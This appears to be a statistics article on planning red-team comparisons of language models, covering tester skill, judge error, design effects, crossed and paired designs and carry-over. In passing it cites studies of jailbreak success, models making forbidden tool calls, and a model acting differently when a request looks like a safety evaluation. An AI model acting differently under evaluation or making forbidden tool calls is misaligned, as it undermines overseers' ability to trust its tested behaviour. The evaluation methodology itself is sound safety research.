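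Some skill works against only one model. Mauboussin (2011), in *Trying and Failing to Untangle Skill and Luck*, notes that a person who thrives in one setting can struggle in another. Suppose half the testers know a trick that always works on model A and never on model B, while the other half know one that does the reverse. The skill share is 1 for each model separately. But every tester succeeds half the time across the two models, so an analyst who pooled the results would see no difference between testers. Each model therefore needs its own ρ, and the variation that pooling hides is the tester-by-model interaction. Cloud and Laber add a similar third component to skill and chance, which in their example captures strategies that beat some opponents and lose to others.

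Finally, a population can be highly skilled and have a skill share of zero. Var(pᵢ) is zero if every tester is an expert who succeeds 60% of the time, and also if every tester is a novice who succeeds 2% of the time. In an equal mix of these experts and novices, ρ is 0.39. Mauboussin calls the decline of measurable skill among experts the paradox of skill. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he gave the example of baseball, where worldwide recruitment and better training have narrowed the differences between players and left more to luck. A company that hires only elite testers may likewise find a skill share near zero, but this would not show that attacking the model takes no skill or that amateurs would do as well.

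### Which kinds of luck average out

Luck can enter a trial when the tester thinks of an attack, when the model generates a response, and when the judge scores it. More trials of the right kind reduce the effect of the first two, but some judge errors remain however many trials there are.

Let *q* be the probability that the model fails on a particular prompt. The luck component then splits again:

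E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = E[Var(q | tester i)] + E[q(1 − q)]

E[Var(q | tester i)] measures the luck in which idea the tester comes up with, and E[q(1 − q)] measures the luck in the model's sampling. Wang divides the variation in ordinary benchmarks the same way, into variation across questions and variation across a model's answers to the same question.

Suppose that testers are equally able, and that 20% of the prompts they think of cause a failure half the time while the rest never do. The failure rate is 10%. The luck of the idea has a variance of 0.04 and the luck of sampling 0.05, which add up to 0.09, the usual variance for a single pass-or-fail result at that rate. With 100 prompts and one response to each, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.09 / 100), or 3.0 percentage points. Generating ten responses to each prompt reduces it to √(0.04 / 100 + 0.05 / 1,000), or 2.1 points. More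 responses to the same prompts cannot reduce the standard error below 2.0 points. If the evaluator instead uses the 1,000 responses on 1,000 new prompts, the standard error is 0.9 points.

New prompts are therefore better than repeated responses when both take the same effort. But a human tester may need an hour to devise an attack that a computer can repeat in seconds, so repeating it is a quick way to remove sampling luck. In Wang's example of a test with 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated answers reduces the standard error of the difference between two models from 6 points to 4.

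How much repetition helps also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Chouldechova and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and generated 49 responses to each from Llama 2 chat models at many settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to work, while others that had almost never worked began to work occasionally. Two settings can therefore have the same failure rate and total variance but differ in how much of the luck comes from the prompt and how much from sampling.

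Greedy decoding is the extreme case, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. Each prompt then either always works or never does, so repeating it adds no information. Beyer and colleagues reported in 2025 that most robustness research used greedy decoding, and warned that a model that looks safe with greedy decoding may still produce harmful responses at the settings people use.

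They also warn that randomness in sampling a model's responses adds noise to small studies. For 75 successes on 150 prompts against a deterministic model, they calculate a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%, and say the true uncertainty is probably higher, partly because of sampling. But if the evaluator generates one response to each independently chosen prompt, the interval already allows for sampling. When each result is scored 1 or 0 and the average is 50%, the variance is 0.25 whether the prompt or the model's randomness decides the outcome.

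### Judge error

Random judge errors make skill harder to detect. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of harmless responses as successes, whoever the tester is. A tester whose true success rate is *pᵢ* then has an expected observed rate of 0.05 + 0.85*pᵢ*. In the population where one tester in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, these errors reduce the observed skill share from 1 to 0.56. If the judge makes the same errors on both models, they also shrink a true 10-point gap to 8.5 points, however many trials there are.

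Judge errors can also be mistaken for tester skill. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks containing nonsense strings may provoke garbled answers that judges wrongly count as successes. A tester who favours such attacks would benefit from this error repeatedly, and the analyst would treat the advantage as a lasting difference between testers.

Asking the same judge to score a response again reduces only the errors that vary between scorings, which may be a small part of the total. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied 141 responses from four models to prompts from a safety benchmark, each scored by three judge models. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Variation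 between repeated scorings accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each, would reduce the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many scorings. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many scorings as the original setup.

Those percentages describe a single average score, and a comparison of two models may be less sensitive to the choice of judge. If the same judge scores both models, much of its error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, but only if the judge is equally strict with each model. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on more than five million responses and found that they differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. The models in the latter comparison were all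 derived from Mistral 7B, so a judge may not be equally strict even with closely related models.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on attacked models' responses, in a sample split equally between harmful and harmless ones. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This was an unusually hard test, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. Still, the judges shared many errors. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% on responses that all the other judges had misjudged. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

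More attempts can make a judge's errors more damaging when a single flagged response counts as success. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses, assuming its errors are independent. Beyer and colleagues therefore advise researchers to screen the successes by hand when an attack involves many attempts. They also suggest checking a sample of about 100 verdicts by hand for any new attack or defence. An evaluator comparing two models needs such a sample from each.

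## How tester skill raises the number of testers needed

In a separate-groups design, different testers attack each model, as when the company sent ten people to model A and ten others to model B. This prevents testers from using a trick they discovered on A against B, but one model may get better testers by chance. In the population where one tester in ten succeeds on 55% of attempts and everyone else on 5% (a skill share, ρ, of 0.25), a random group of ten contains no expert 35% of the time. In 45% of studies, one model faces at least one expert and the other faces none, which creates an expected gap of at least five percentage points even if the models are equally safe.

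Medical researchers have the same problem when each therapist delivers only one of the treatments in a trial. *Cost-efficient designs for three-arm trials with treatment delivered by health professionals* likens this arrangement to a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers assign each group of patients, such as everyone at a hospital, to one treatment. The formulas for cluster randomised trials also apply to red teaming, with testers in place of hospitals and each tester's trials in place of patients.

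### The design effect

Suppose that *k* testers each make *m* trials against a model. A tester's observed success rate varies for two reasons. Testers have different success probabilities, whose variance is ρp(1 − p) by the definition of ρ. Luck also moves each tester's observed rate away from that tester's own probability. For a single trial the luck component is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p), and averaging over *m* trials divides it by *m*. The variance of one tester's rate is therefore

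p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Averaging the rates of *k* independently chosen testers divides this by *k*:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (km)

The factor in square brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which is how much repeated trials by the same tester inflate the variance. The rest of the formula is the variance for *km* independent trials. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally precise.

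With ten trials per tester and a correlation of ρ = 0.25 between the same tester's trials, the design effect is 3.25, so the company's 100 trials per model give as much information as about 31 independent trials. The standard error of its ten-point gap rises from 6.1 to 11.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to 31 points.

If each tester makes only one attempt, the design effect is 1 whatever the value of the skill share ρ, so an evaluator who could recruit hundreds of people for one attempt each would not need to know ρ.

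### Testers needed to detect a fall from 10% to 5%

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, calculate the sample size for comparing two proportions by multiplying the number needed if trials were independent by the design effect.

The table applies this to the 432 independent trials per model needed to compare failure rates of 10% and 5%, assuming every tester runs 50 trials and ρ is the same for both models.

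| Skill share, ρ | Design effect | Trials per model | Testers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 432 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 643 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | about 2,550 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | about 6,800 | 136 |

Even a skill share of 0.01 raises the requirement by half. On model A, that share means testers' success rates have a standard deviation of only three percentage points, so many testers succeed on between 7% and 13% of attempts. An evaluator could easily overlook differences this small. Much larger skill shares are plausible where individual ability matters. Kahan and Morris (2013), in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, cite a collection of 45 estimates of the same quantity from surgical trials, of which 42% were above 0.05 and 16% above 0.20.

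The result also depends on the assumption that ρ is the same for both models. If B halves every tester's chance of success, it also halves the differences between testers. A ρ of 0.1 on A then becomes 0.047 on B, and the comparison needs 44 testers per model instead of 51.

The first two rows of the table slightly understate the number of testers needed, because the formula uses the normal approximation, which gives too low a number when there are few testers. Rutterford and colleagues describe the simple remedy of adding one cluster (here, one tester) to each group, which raises 9 testers to 10 and 13 to 14.

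### The limit on what extra trials can do

As the number of trials per tester grows, the variance of the estimated failure rate falls towards p(1 − p)ρ/k but never below it. Extra trials reduce the effect of luck on each tester's result, but they provide no information about testers who did not take part. The effective sample size therefore cannot exceed k/ρ, or 1/ρ independent trials per tester. This limit is 100 trials per tester when ρ is 0.01, ten when it is 0.1 and just over three when it is 0.3.

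*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check based on this limit. A study can reach its intended power only if the number of clusters in each group exceeds *n*ρ, where *n* is the sample size needed if observations were independent. With 432 trials and ρ = 0.1, *n*ρ is 43.2, so a comparison with fewer than 44 testers per model cannot reach 80% power. The next table gives the number of testers needed per model for different workloads, again for failure rates of 10% and 5%.

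| Skill share, ρ | 1 trial each | 10 trials each | 50 trials each | No limit on trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 432 | 44 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 432 | 48 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 432 | 83 | 51 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 432 | 160 | 136 | 130 |

When ρ is 0.3, 160 testers making ten attempts each have the same power as 136 testers making 50 each, but the smaller group has to run 6,800 trials instead of 1,600. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what it costs to recruit a tester.

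Hemming and colleagues applied the check to a planned trial of support workers for new mothers. The region had 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each group, and the researchers wanted to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If the mothers' outcomes were independent, they would have needed 385 mothers per group. Similar trials had found ρ between 0.005 and 0.07. With ρ at 0.005, 22 mothers per team were enough. With ρ at 0.07, the trial needed at least 27 teams per group (385 × 0.07), so with only 20, no number of mothers could give it 80% power. The smallest increase it could detect at that ρ was about 12 points, which would take 189 mothers per team.

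If a red-team comparison has ten testers per model, each making 50 trials, and ρ is 0.1, it has a 24% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%. Unlimited trials per tester would raise this chance to only 27%, and the failure rate would still have to fall from 10% to about 1% for the study to have 80% power. Hemming and colleagues strongly discourage assuming a lower ρ to make the calculation work, because the study will probably have less power than planned.

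Repeating a benchmark has the same limit, with problems taking the place of testers. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each with each of two prompts. For the median model, lasting differences between problems accounted for about 74% of the variance in single runs, so running every problem indefinitely would have narrowed its confidence interval by only 14%. For a given model, 80% of the problems produced five passes or five failures, mostly because they were too easy or too hard. The researchers ran the models at a low temperature. Repetition would help more if sampling were more random, because chance would account for more of the variance.

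The limit also makes a clean record, one with no failures, weaker evidence. If trials are independent, a model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of resisting 300 attacks. Suppose instead that one tester in ten succeeds on 10% of attempts and the others never do, which gives the same 1% average. If ten testers make 30 attempts each, the chance of a clean record is 37%, mainly because the group often contains nobody who can break the model. To reduce that chance below 5%, the evaluator needs at least 29 testers, however long each one works.

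Kaur recommends reporting ρ and the effective sample size alongside any such result, but warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for a confidence bound. The effective sample size describes variance and only roughly predicts the chance of seeing no failures. In this example it is 82.5, which would imply a 44% chance of no failures instead of 37%. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which represents the testers' different success probabilities directly.

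### Unequal workloads

The design effect above assumes that all testers make the same number of attempts. In practice some work longer than others, and if the analyst pools all the trials into one rate, the busiest testers have the most influence on it. Rutterford and colleagues give the design effect for this case as

1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ

Here m̄ is the average number of trials per tester, and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the number of trials per tester divided by m̄.

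Suppose one tester in five makes 150 attempts and the other four make 25 each. The average is still 50, but the CV is 1, and the busiest fifth of testers make 60% of the attempts. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect rises from 5.9 to 10.9, so comparing failure rates of 10% and 5% requires 95 testers per model instead of 51.

Pooling causes much of this loss. If the analyst calculates each tester's own success rate and averages those rates with equal weight, the requirement falls to 57 testers, and the most precise weighting would lower it only to 56. Equal weighting also avoids a bias in the pooled rate, which overstates how often a randomly chosen tester succeeds when the best testers make the most attempts. Smaller differences in workload matter little, and Rutterford and colleagues recommend adjusting for them when CV is above 0.23. At a CV of 0.23, the example needs 54 testers with pooling.

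### False findings from counting every attempt

An analyst who treats all attempts as independent understates the standard error by a factor of the square root of the design effect. When two models are equally safe and separate groups of testers make 50 attempts each, a test at the 5% level finds a significant difference in about 11% of studies if ρ is 0.01, 42% if it is 0.1 and 62% if it is 0.3. At ρ = 0.1, raising the number of attempts per tester to 500 increases the false positive rate from 42% to 78%, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the true one barely changes. Hiring more testers does not bring the rate back to 5% either if the analyst still treats attempts as independent.

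Kahan and Morris found the same pattern in simulated trials of therapies that had no effect. Each therapist treated patients in only one group of the trial, with an average of ten or twenty patients per therapist. Ignoring which therapist treated each patient produced false findings in 13.6% of trials when ρ was 0.05 and 21.5% when it was 0.10. Analyzing one average per therapist brought the rate back to about 5%.

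Scientists call this mistake pseudoreplication, or false replication, and it is common. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found the mistake in 12% of the papers. Another 36% may have contained it but didn't include enough information to tell.

Language models make it easy to collect many repeated observations, so the potential error is larger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their responses as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Qiu found that when analysts ignored such grouping for 100 maths problems drawn from ten templates, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the model's true score only 51% of the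 time.

Keeping only one run of each repeated test can show which findings depend on the repetition. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether six models would make forbidden tool calls, such as querying confidential patient records. They ran each model under three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) and compared the prompts in pairs. Of the 18 comparisons, 16 were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the researchers had run each configuration (a particular scenario, wording and set of conditions) three times, and their test treated the runs as independent. They therefore repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen run per configuration, which cut the sample from about 252 to 84 runs per model and prompt. Of the 16 comparisons, 13 remained significant across 100 random selections.

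The 13 surviving findings are convincing with respect to repeated runs. The design effect for three runs is 1 + 2ρ, which is at most 3, so discarding two runs in three is at least as strict as the correct adjustment. Because the check can be stricter than necessary, it does not show that the other three findings were false. They were the smallest of the 16 effects, and a third of the data gives less power to detect small effects. The 84 remaining observations are also not fully independent, because each of the 42 scenarios appears in two wordings. The clusters are configurations rather than testers, so the check does not measure how results would change with different attackers.

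An analyst can avoid both the false findings and the loss of data by using every trial to calculate one success rate per tester, then comparing the two groups of rates with an ordinary t-test, which allows for small samples. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (Kahan, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) simulated this method with as few as six clusters in total, and the rate of false findings stayed close to 5%. More elaborate methods analyse individual observations while modelling the clusters, but their standard versions assume many clusters. With six, two common ones produced false findings about 8.5% and 18.5% of the time. Both were still slightly above 5% with 70 clusters, but corrections for small samples fixed both methods.

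A study's conclusion can depend on the choice of statistical method. Kahan and colleagues reanalysed a trial of blood transfusion policies with 936 patients in six clusters, where the estimate of ρ was only 0.01. Methods unsuited to so few clusters gave *p*-values of 0.01 or less, which usually count as strong evidence of a difference. Suitable methods gave *p*-values between 0.04 and 0.15.

No analysis can make up for having only one tester per model. Qiu estimated the uncertainty in models' scores on 40 programming tasks by resampling the software projects that the tasks came from. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one. A study that uses one automated attacker against each model has the same problem, however many attempts the attacker makes.

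### If only these testers matter

If a company only wants to know how its own testers fared, variation between testers no longer adds error to each group's rate. The remaining error comes from luck and has an average variance of p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/(km). At ρ = 0.25, the standard error of the company's ten-point gap falls from 11.0 points to 5.3, which is lower than the 6.1 points from treating all the attempts as independent.

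Zhou and colleagues measured a similar contrast on their programming benchmark. Intervals that treated all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only the benchmark's 99 problems. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

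If the company uses the smaller standard error, it can't make any claim about attackers other than the ones in its test. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* similarly warns that when an experiment measures the same mouse repeatedly, treating the measurements as independent can produce false findings about mice in general.

With separate groups, even the narrow claim about these twenty testers mixes differences between testers with differences between the models. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that whether standard errors should allow for clusters depends on the study's design and cannot be determined from the data alone. In one of their simulations, the adjustment made the standard error 25 times as large even though the unadjusted figure was correct. An adjustment is necessary if the population of interest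 includes clusters that the study did not sample, or if the researchers assigned whole clusters to one treatment or the other. The first reason does not apply to a claim about only these twenty people, but the second does, because the company assigned each person, with all of that person's attempts, to a single model. A different random split of the same twenty people would have produced a different gap.

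If switching from A to B reduces every tester's chance of success by the same amount, randomly splitting the company's twenty testers between the models adds as much uncertainty to a claim about those twenty as to a claim about testers in general. If the switch affects some testers more than others, the usual adjustment overstates the uncertainty for the twenty, but the split still adds some. To learn which model is harder for its own testers to break, the company has to let all twenty attack both.

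## Having the same testers attack both models

If all twenty of the company's testers attack both models, an unusually strong group raises both failure rates, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of that effect. Statisticians call this a crossed design. When testers who do well against A also do well against B, a crossed design can require far fewer people than separate groups, and sometimes fewer trials than a comparison in which skill doesn't affect the outcome.

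### The variance of the gap

Suppose that tester *i* succeeds with probability pᵢA on model A and pᵢB on model B. The difference, δᵢ = pᵢA − pᵢB, is that tester's own gap, and its average over the population of testers is δ. Each of *k* testers makes *m* trials against each model. A tester's observed gap varies because testers have different true gaps and because luck affects every trial. Averaging over *k* testers gives

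Var(δ̂) = Var(δᵢ)/k + (L_A + L_B)/(km)

L_A and L_B are the luck components for the two models, each equal to (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) with that model's own ρ and *p*. Var(δᵢ) is the tester-by-model interaction, which measures how much testers differ in their advantage against one model over the other. It can be written as

Var(δᵢ) = Var(pᵢA) + Var(pᵢB) − 2Cov(pᵢA, pᵢB)

With separate groups, the same formula applies without the covariance term. Crossing therefore helps most when success on A predicts success on B.

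With the same testers and the same number of trials, having every tester attack both models never makes the estimate less precise than splitting the testers between the models, as long as attacking one model does not affect how a tester does on the other. Suppose 2*k* testers make *m* trials each. If half of them attack each model, the skill variance is [Var(pᵢA) + Var(pᵢB)]/k. If every tester divides their trials equally between the models, the skill variance is Var(δᵢ)/(2k). This is smaller by Var(pᵢA + pᵢB)/(2k), which cannot be negative. The luck term is the same in both designs.

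The company's twenty testers could each make five attempts on each model instead of ten on one, which keeps the total at 100 trials per model. Suppose ρ is 0.25 on A and every tester succeeds on B two-thirds as often as on A. The standard error of the gap is then 5.7 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for separate groups and 6.1 if all testers were equally skilled. An observed gap of ten points would still not be significant (*z* = 1.76). If the claim is only about these twenty testers, the interaction term drops out and the standard error is 5.4 points.

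The analyst subtracts each tester's success rate on B from the same tester's rate on A, then applies a paired t-test to the twenty differences. The spread of these differences already includes both luck and the interaction between tester and model, so the test does not require separate estimates of the two, although mixed models can provide them.

### When skill cancels

If the gap between the models is the same for every tester, Var(δᵢ) is zero and luck is the only remaining source of variance. Comparing failure rates of 10% and 5% then takes about 432(1 − ρ) trials per model, where ρ is the share of the two models' summed variance that comes from skill. That is 389 trials when ρ is 0.1 and 302 when it is 0.3. With a separate group of testers for each model and 50 trials per tester, the comparison took about 2,550 and 6,800 trials per model at the same values of ρ. A larger skill share now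 reduces the number of trials needed, because the variance from skill cancels and less of the total comes from luck.

This result can occur in the earlier population, where one tester in ten succeeds on 55% of attempts against A and everyone else succeeds on 5%. If B lowers every rate by five percentage points, the experts succeed on 50% of attempts and the others never succeed. The average success rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the comparison needs 291 trials per model.

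This example works only because the weaker testers had five points to lose. A tester who succeeds on 2% of attempts against A cannot do five points worse against B, because a success rate cannot fall below zero. When failures are rare, many testers are likely to be in that position, so exact cancellation is impossible. The strong testers must then lose more than five points for the average to fall by five, and the interaction is no longer zero.

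### When the new model halves every tester's success rate

A proportional change is more plausible when failure rates are low. For example, a filter might block half of the attacks that work on A, whoever sends them. Each tester's rate on B and the gap between their two rates are then both half their rate on A. If ρ is 0.3 on A, the variance of the testers' rates there is 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027. The variance on B and the interaction are each a quarter of that, 0.00675.

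With unlimited trials, luck no longer affects each tester's measured failure rates. Separate groups need 7.85 × (0.027 + 0.00675) / 0.0025, or 106 testers per model and 212 in all. The crossed design needs 7.85 × 0.00675 / 0.0025, or 22 testers in all. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that a medical trial in which each patient receives both treatments can match an ordinary trial while using half as many participants, and needs fewer still because results from the same person tend to be similar. Using every tester twice reduces 212 to 106, and the similarity between a tester's two rates reduces 106 to 22.

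| Trials per tester on each model attacked | Separate groups, testers in all | Crossed design, testers in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 864 | 347 |
| 10 | 278 | 54 |
| 50 | 226 | 28 |
| No limit | 212 | 22 |

Testers in the crossed design each do twice the work shown in the first column because they attack both models. Giving testers in the separate groups the same workload barely reduces the number of people needed, since 100 trials each would still require 220 people. These figures use the normal approximation, and correcting for the small sample raises the requirement of 22 testers to about 24.

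In the crossed design, extra trials with the same testers still help only up to a limit, but that limit depends on the interaction instead of the full differences in skill. In this example, crossing needs fewer trials than the pure-chance figure of 432 per model only if each tester makes fewer than five attempts on each model. At ten attempts it needs 540 trials per model, and at 50 it needs 1,400.

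Attackers' success rates on two models can be closely related. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), eight language models attacked the same two Llama models, with 1,500 prompts for each combination. The attackers tried to provoke answers that contradicted a supplied text, so the study tested accuracy rather than safety. Their success rates had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points on the smaller Llama model and 3.7 on the larger, but the differences between each attacker's two rates had a standard deviation of only 1.3. This gives a standard error of about 0.45 points for the average gap between the two models. With eight different attackers for each model, the standard error would be about 1.6, and reaching 0.45 again would take about 100 attackers per model.

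The difference between the two models still depended somewhat on the attacker. Six of the eight attackers did slightly better against the smaller model, but the most successful one, Phi-3.5-mini, succeeded on 10.3% of attempts against the smaller model and 13.0% against the larger one. Averaged over all eight attackers, the success rates against the two models differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Without Phi-3.5-mini, the average would have been about half a point higher against the smaller model.

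### Pairing individual attacks

An evaluator can also pair single trials, for instance by sending the same prompt to both models. In each pair, both models fail, neither fails, only A fails or only B fails. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only A fails, *c* the number in which only B fails and *N* the total number of pairs, the observed gap in failure rates is (b − c)/N. Pairs in which both models have the same outcome do not favour either model.

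McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. If the models are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either model. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with two methods tried on 20 tasks. Both methods succeed on seven tasks and both fail on four. The new method alone succeeds on eight, and the old method alone on one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one is 3.9%, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing and compares 15 successes in 20 with 8 in 20, would give 5.4%.

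For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed is approximately

N = 7.85 (D − δ²) / δ²

where *D* is the share of pairs in which the models disagree. If failure rates are 10% and 5% and the outcomes are unrelated, the models disagree on 14% of pairs and the formula gives the familiar 432. If every prompt that defeats B also defeats A, they disagree on only 5%, and 149 pairs are enough. No stronger pairing is possible at these rates, because the models must disagree on at least 5% of prompts to produce a five-point gap. For rare failures whose rate halves, pairing can reduce the number of trials by a factor of about three at most.

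Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed, using real benchmark results from five open models on four tests. This gave 40 comparisons between pairs of models. In every comparison, the paired calculation required fewer questions than the formula for independent samples, by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, including all seven with gaps of two points or less.

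These pairs were benchmark questions, and the saving came from models tending to do badly on the same questions. A red-team evaluator can expect a similar saving when the same attacks tend to work on both models. The saving will be smaller if one developer has already trained its model to resist those attacks, because an attack's success on one model then predicts little about its success on the other.

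Planners can easily halve the required sample size by mistake when they adjust an ordinary calculation for pairing. When the two success rates are similar, the correct adjustment is to multiply the number of trials per model for independent samples by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between paired outcomes. In Kotawala's example, the rates are 65% and 60% and *r* is 0.30, so the independent-samples figure of about 1,470 per model becomes roughly 1,028 pairs. A planner who starts from a formula that includes the variance of only one model gets 736 instead, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 515. Kotawala describes this as the user's error, but one that common power calculators make easy, since 736 is a legitimate answer to a different question. Planners can catch the error by checking the unadjusted number against the formula for independent samples.

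The sample size needed can depend more on how often paired outcomes disagree than on the size of the gap. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared one model's responses when a request appeared to be part of a safety evaluation and when it appeared to come from a live user. In a pilot with 20 requests, the model's refusal rate differed by 4.3 points between the two framings, and its rate of harmful compliance by 3.6 points. They forecast that it would take 884 requests to confirm the difference in refusals, but only 439 to confirm the smaller difference in harmful compliance. Harmful compliance did not differ on 14 of the 20 requests, and it changed in the same direction on the other six. Forecasts from such a small pilot are rough, but these show why planners need to estimate how much paired differences vary.

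When two models are very similar, there may be few disagreements to analyse. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 test items, reports that its five best systems disagreed on an average of 3.6% of items. At a stricter 1% significance level, the smallest detectable gap was also 3.6 points, so almost every disagreement would have to favour the same system. The largest gap among the five was 2.8 points.

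McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they usually aren't when one tester contributes many of them. In the halving example with 50 attempts per tester on each model, treating every pair as independent would make the standard error half as large as it should be. Kotawala found a comparable problem when questions belonged to 14 subjects and one model's advantage was concentrated in a few of them. For one pair of models, accounting for this grouping raised the number of questions needed from 5,786 to 39,009, more than the 12,032 on the test. When testers make repeated attempts, the analyst should calculate one difference per tester, as before.

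### Radiologists, psychologists and the choice of goals

Radiologists have long used crossed designs to compare imaging methods. In a typical study, several doctors, called readers, examine images of the same patients made with each method. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software for planning such studies with Obuchowski and Rockette's model. The model divides a reader's score into an overall average, the effect of the imaging method, the reader's general ability, a reader-by-method interaction and an error term. General ability affects both methods equally, so a planner does not need to know how much it varies, but does need to know how much the interaction varies. Hillis and Schartz define the interaction variance as half the variance of readers' true differences, so anyone using their software for red teaming should enter half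 of Var(δᵢ).

In a worked example based on a study of two kinds of MRI scan, the aim is to detect a difference of 0.05 in a standard accuracy score (the probability that a reader rates a diseased patient as more suspicious than a healthy one). A crossed design needs eight readers, 134 patients and 2,144 readings, while a design with separate groups of readers needs 20 readers, 135 patients and 2,700 readings. Crossing reduces the number of readers by a larger proportion than the number of readings. Similarly, in red teaming, it reduces the number of testers by a larger proportion than the number of attempts when testers make many attempts.

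Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for a claim about readers in general, and preferably more. In their example, five readers need 213 patients, but three readers would not be enough even with 2,000. If the claim covers only the five readers in the study, 126 patients are enough.

The patients in these studies are also a sample, like the goals on a red team's list. B may resist requests for phishing pages much better than A but do no better on requests for stolen data, so a different list could give a different gap even with the same testers. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, analyse this problem in psychology, where participants respond to a sample of words, faces or other stimuli. They show that if the number of stimuli is fixed, adding participants may never bring a study to adequate power.

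The variance of the measured gap gains a third component, equal to the variance of the true gap across goals divided by the number of goals. Suppose the true gap averages five percentage points but varies across goals with a standard deviation of ten points. A study with 20 goals cannot exceed 61% power, however many testers it has. It needs at least 32 goals for 80% power, before allowing for luck and differences between testers. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions only about the 20 goals tested can ignore this component.

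Giving testers different goals often lets a study cover more goals with little extra effort. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 participants respond to 15 stimuli each, so the study covers 15 stimuli if everyone shares the same set and 450 if each participant has a separate set. The second design is more powerful when stimuli vary, but writing 450 distinct attack goals may be impractical. Dividing testers into three groups, each with a separate list of 15 goals, would cover 45.

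### What testers carry from one model to the next

The main objection to crossed designs is that attacking one model may change how a tester attacks the other, which medical researchers call carry-over. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends giving patients both treatments only if their condition is stable and the effect of the first treatment disappears soon after they stop taking it. Many trials include a washout period, a break that lets a drug leave the body, but a red-team tester who discovers a trick on model A will probably still know it after a break.

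Randomizing the order deals with one form of the problem. Suppose attacks succeed five points more often on A than on B, and practice raises every tester's success rate by four points on whichever model they attack second. The average gap will be one point among testers who attack A first and nine points among those who attack B first. Averaging the two groups gives the correct five points. But a coin toss for each tester might have 18 of 28 testers attack A first, which would make the pooled estimate 1.1 points too low. Assigning exactly half of the testers to each order, or giving the two orders equal weight in the analysis, prevents this.

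Balancing the order does not remove the bias if what testers learn carries over more in one direction than the other. Suppose the true gap is five points, and attacking A first raises success on B by four points, because A is easier to break and testers learn more from it, while attacking B first raises success on A by only one. The average gap is then one point among testers who start with A and six among those who start with B, so the overall estimate is 3.5 points instead of five. In general, the estimate is off by half the difference between the two carry-over effects, and adding testers does not reduce that bias.

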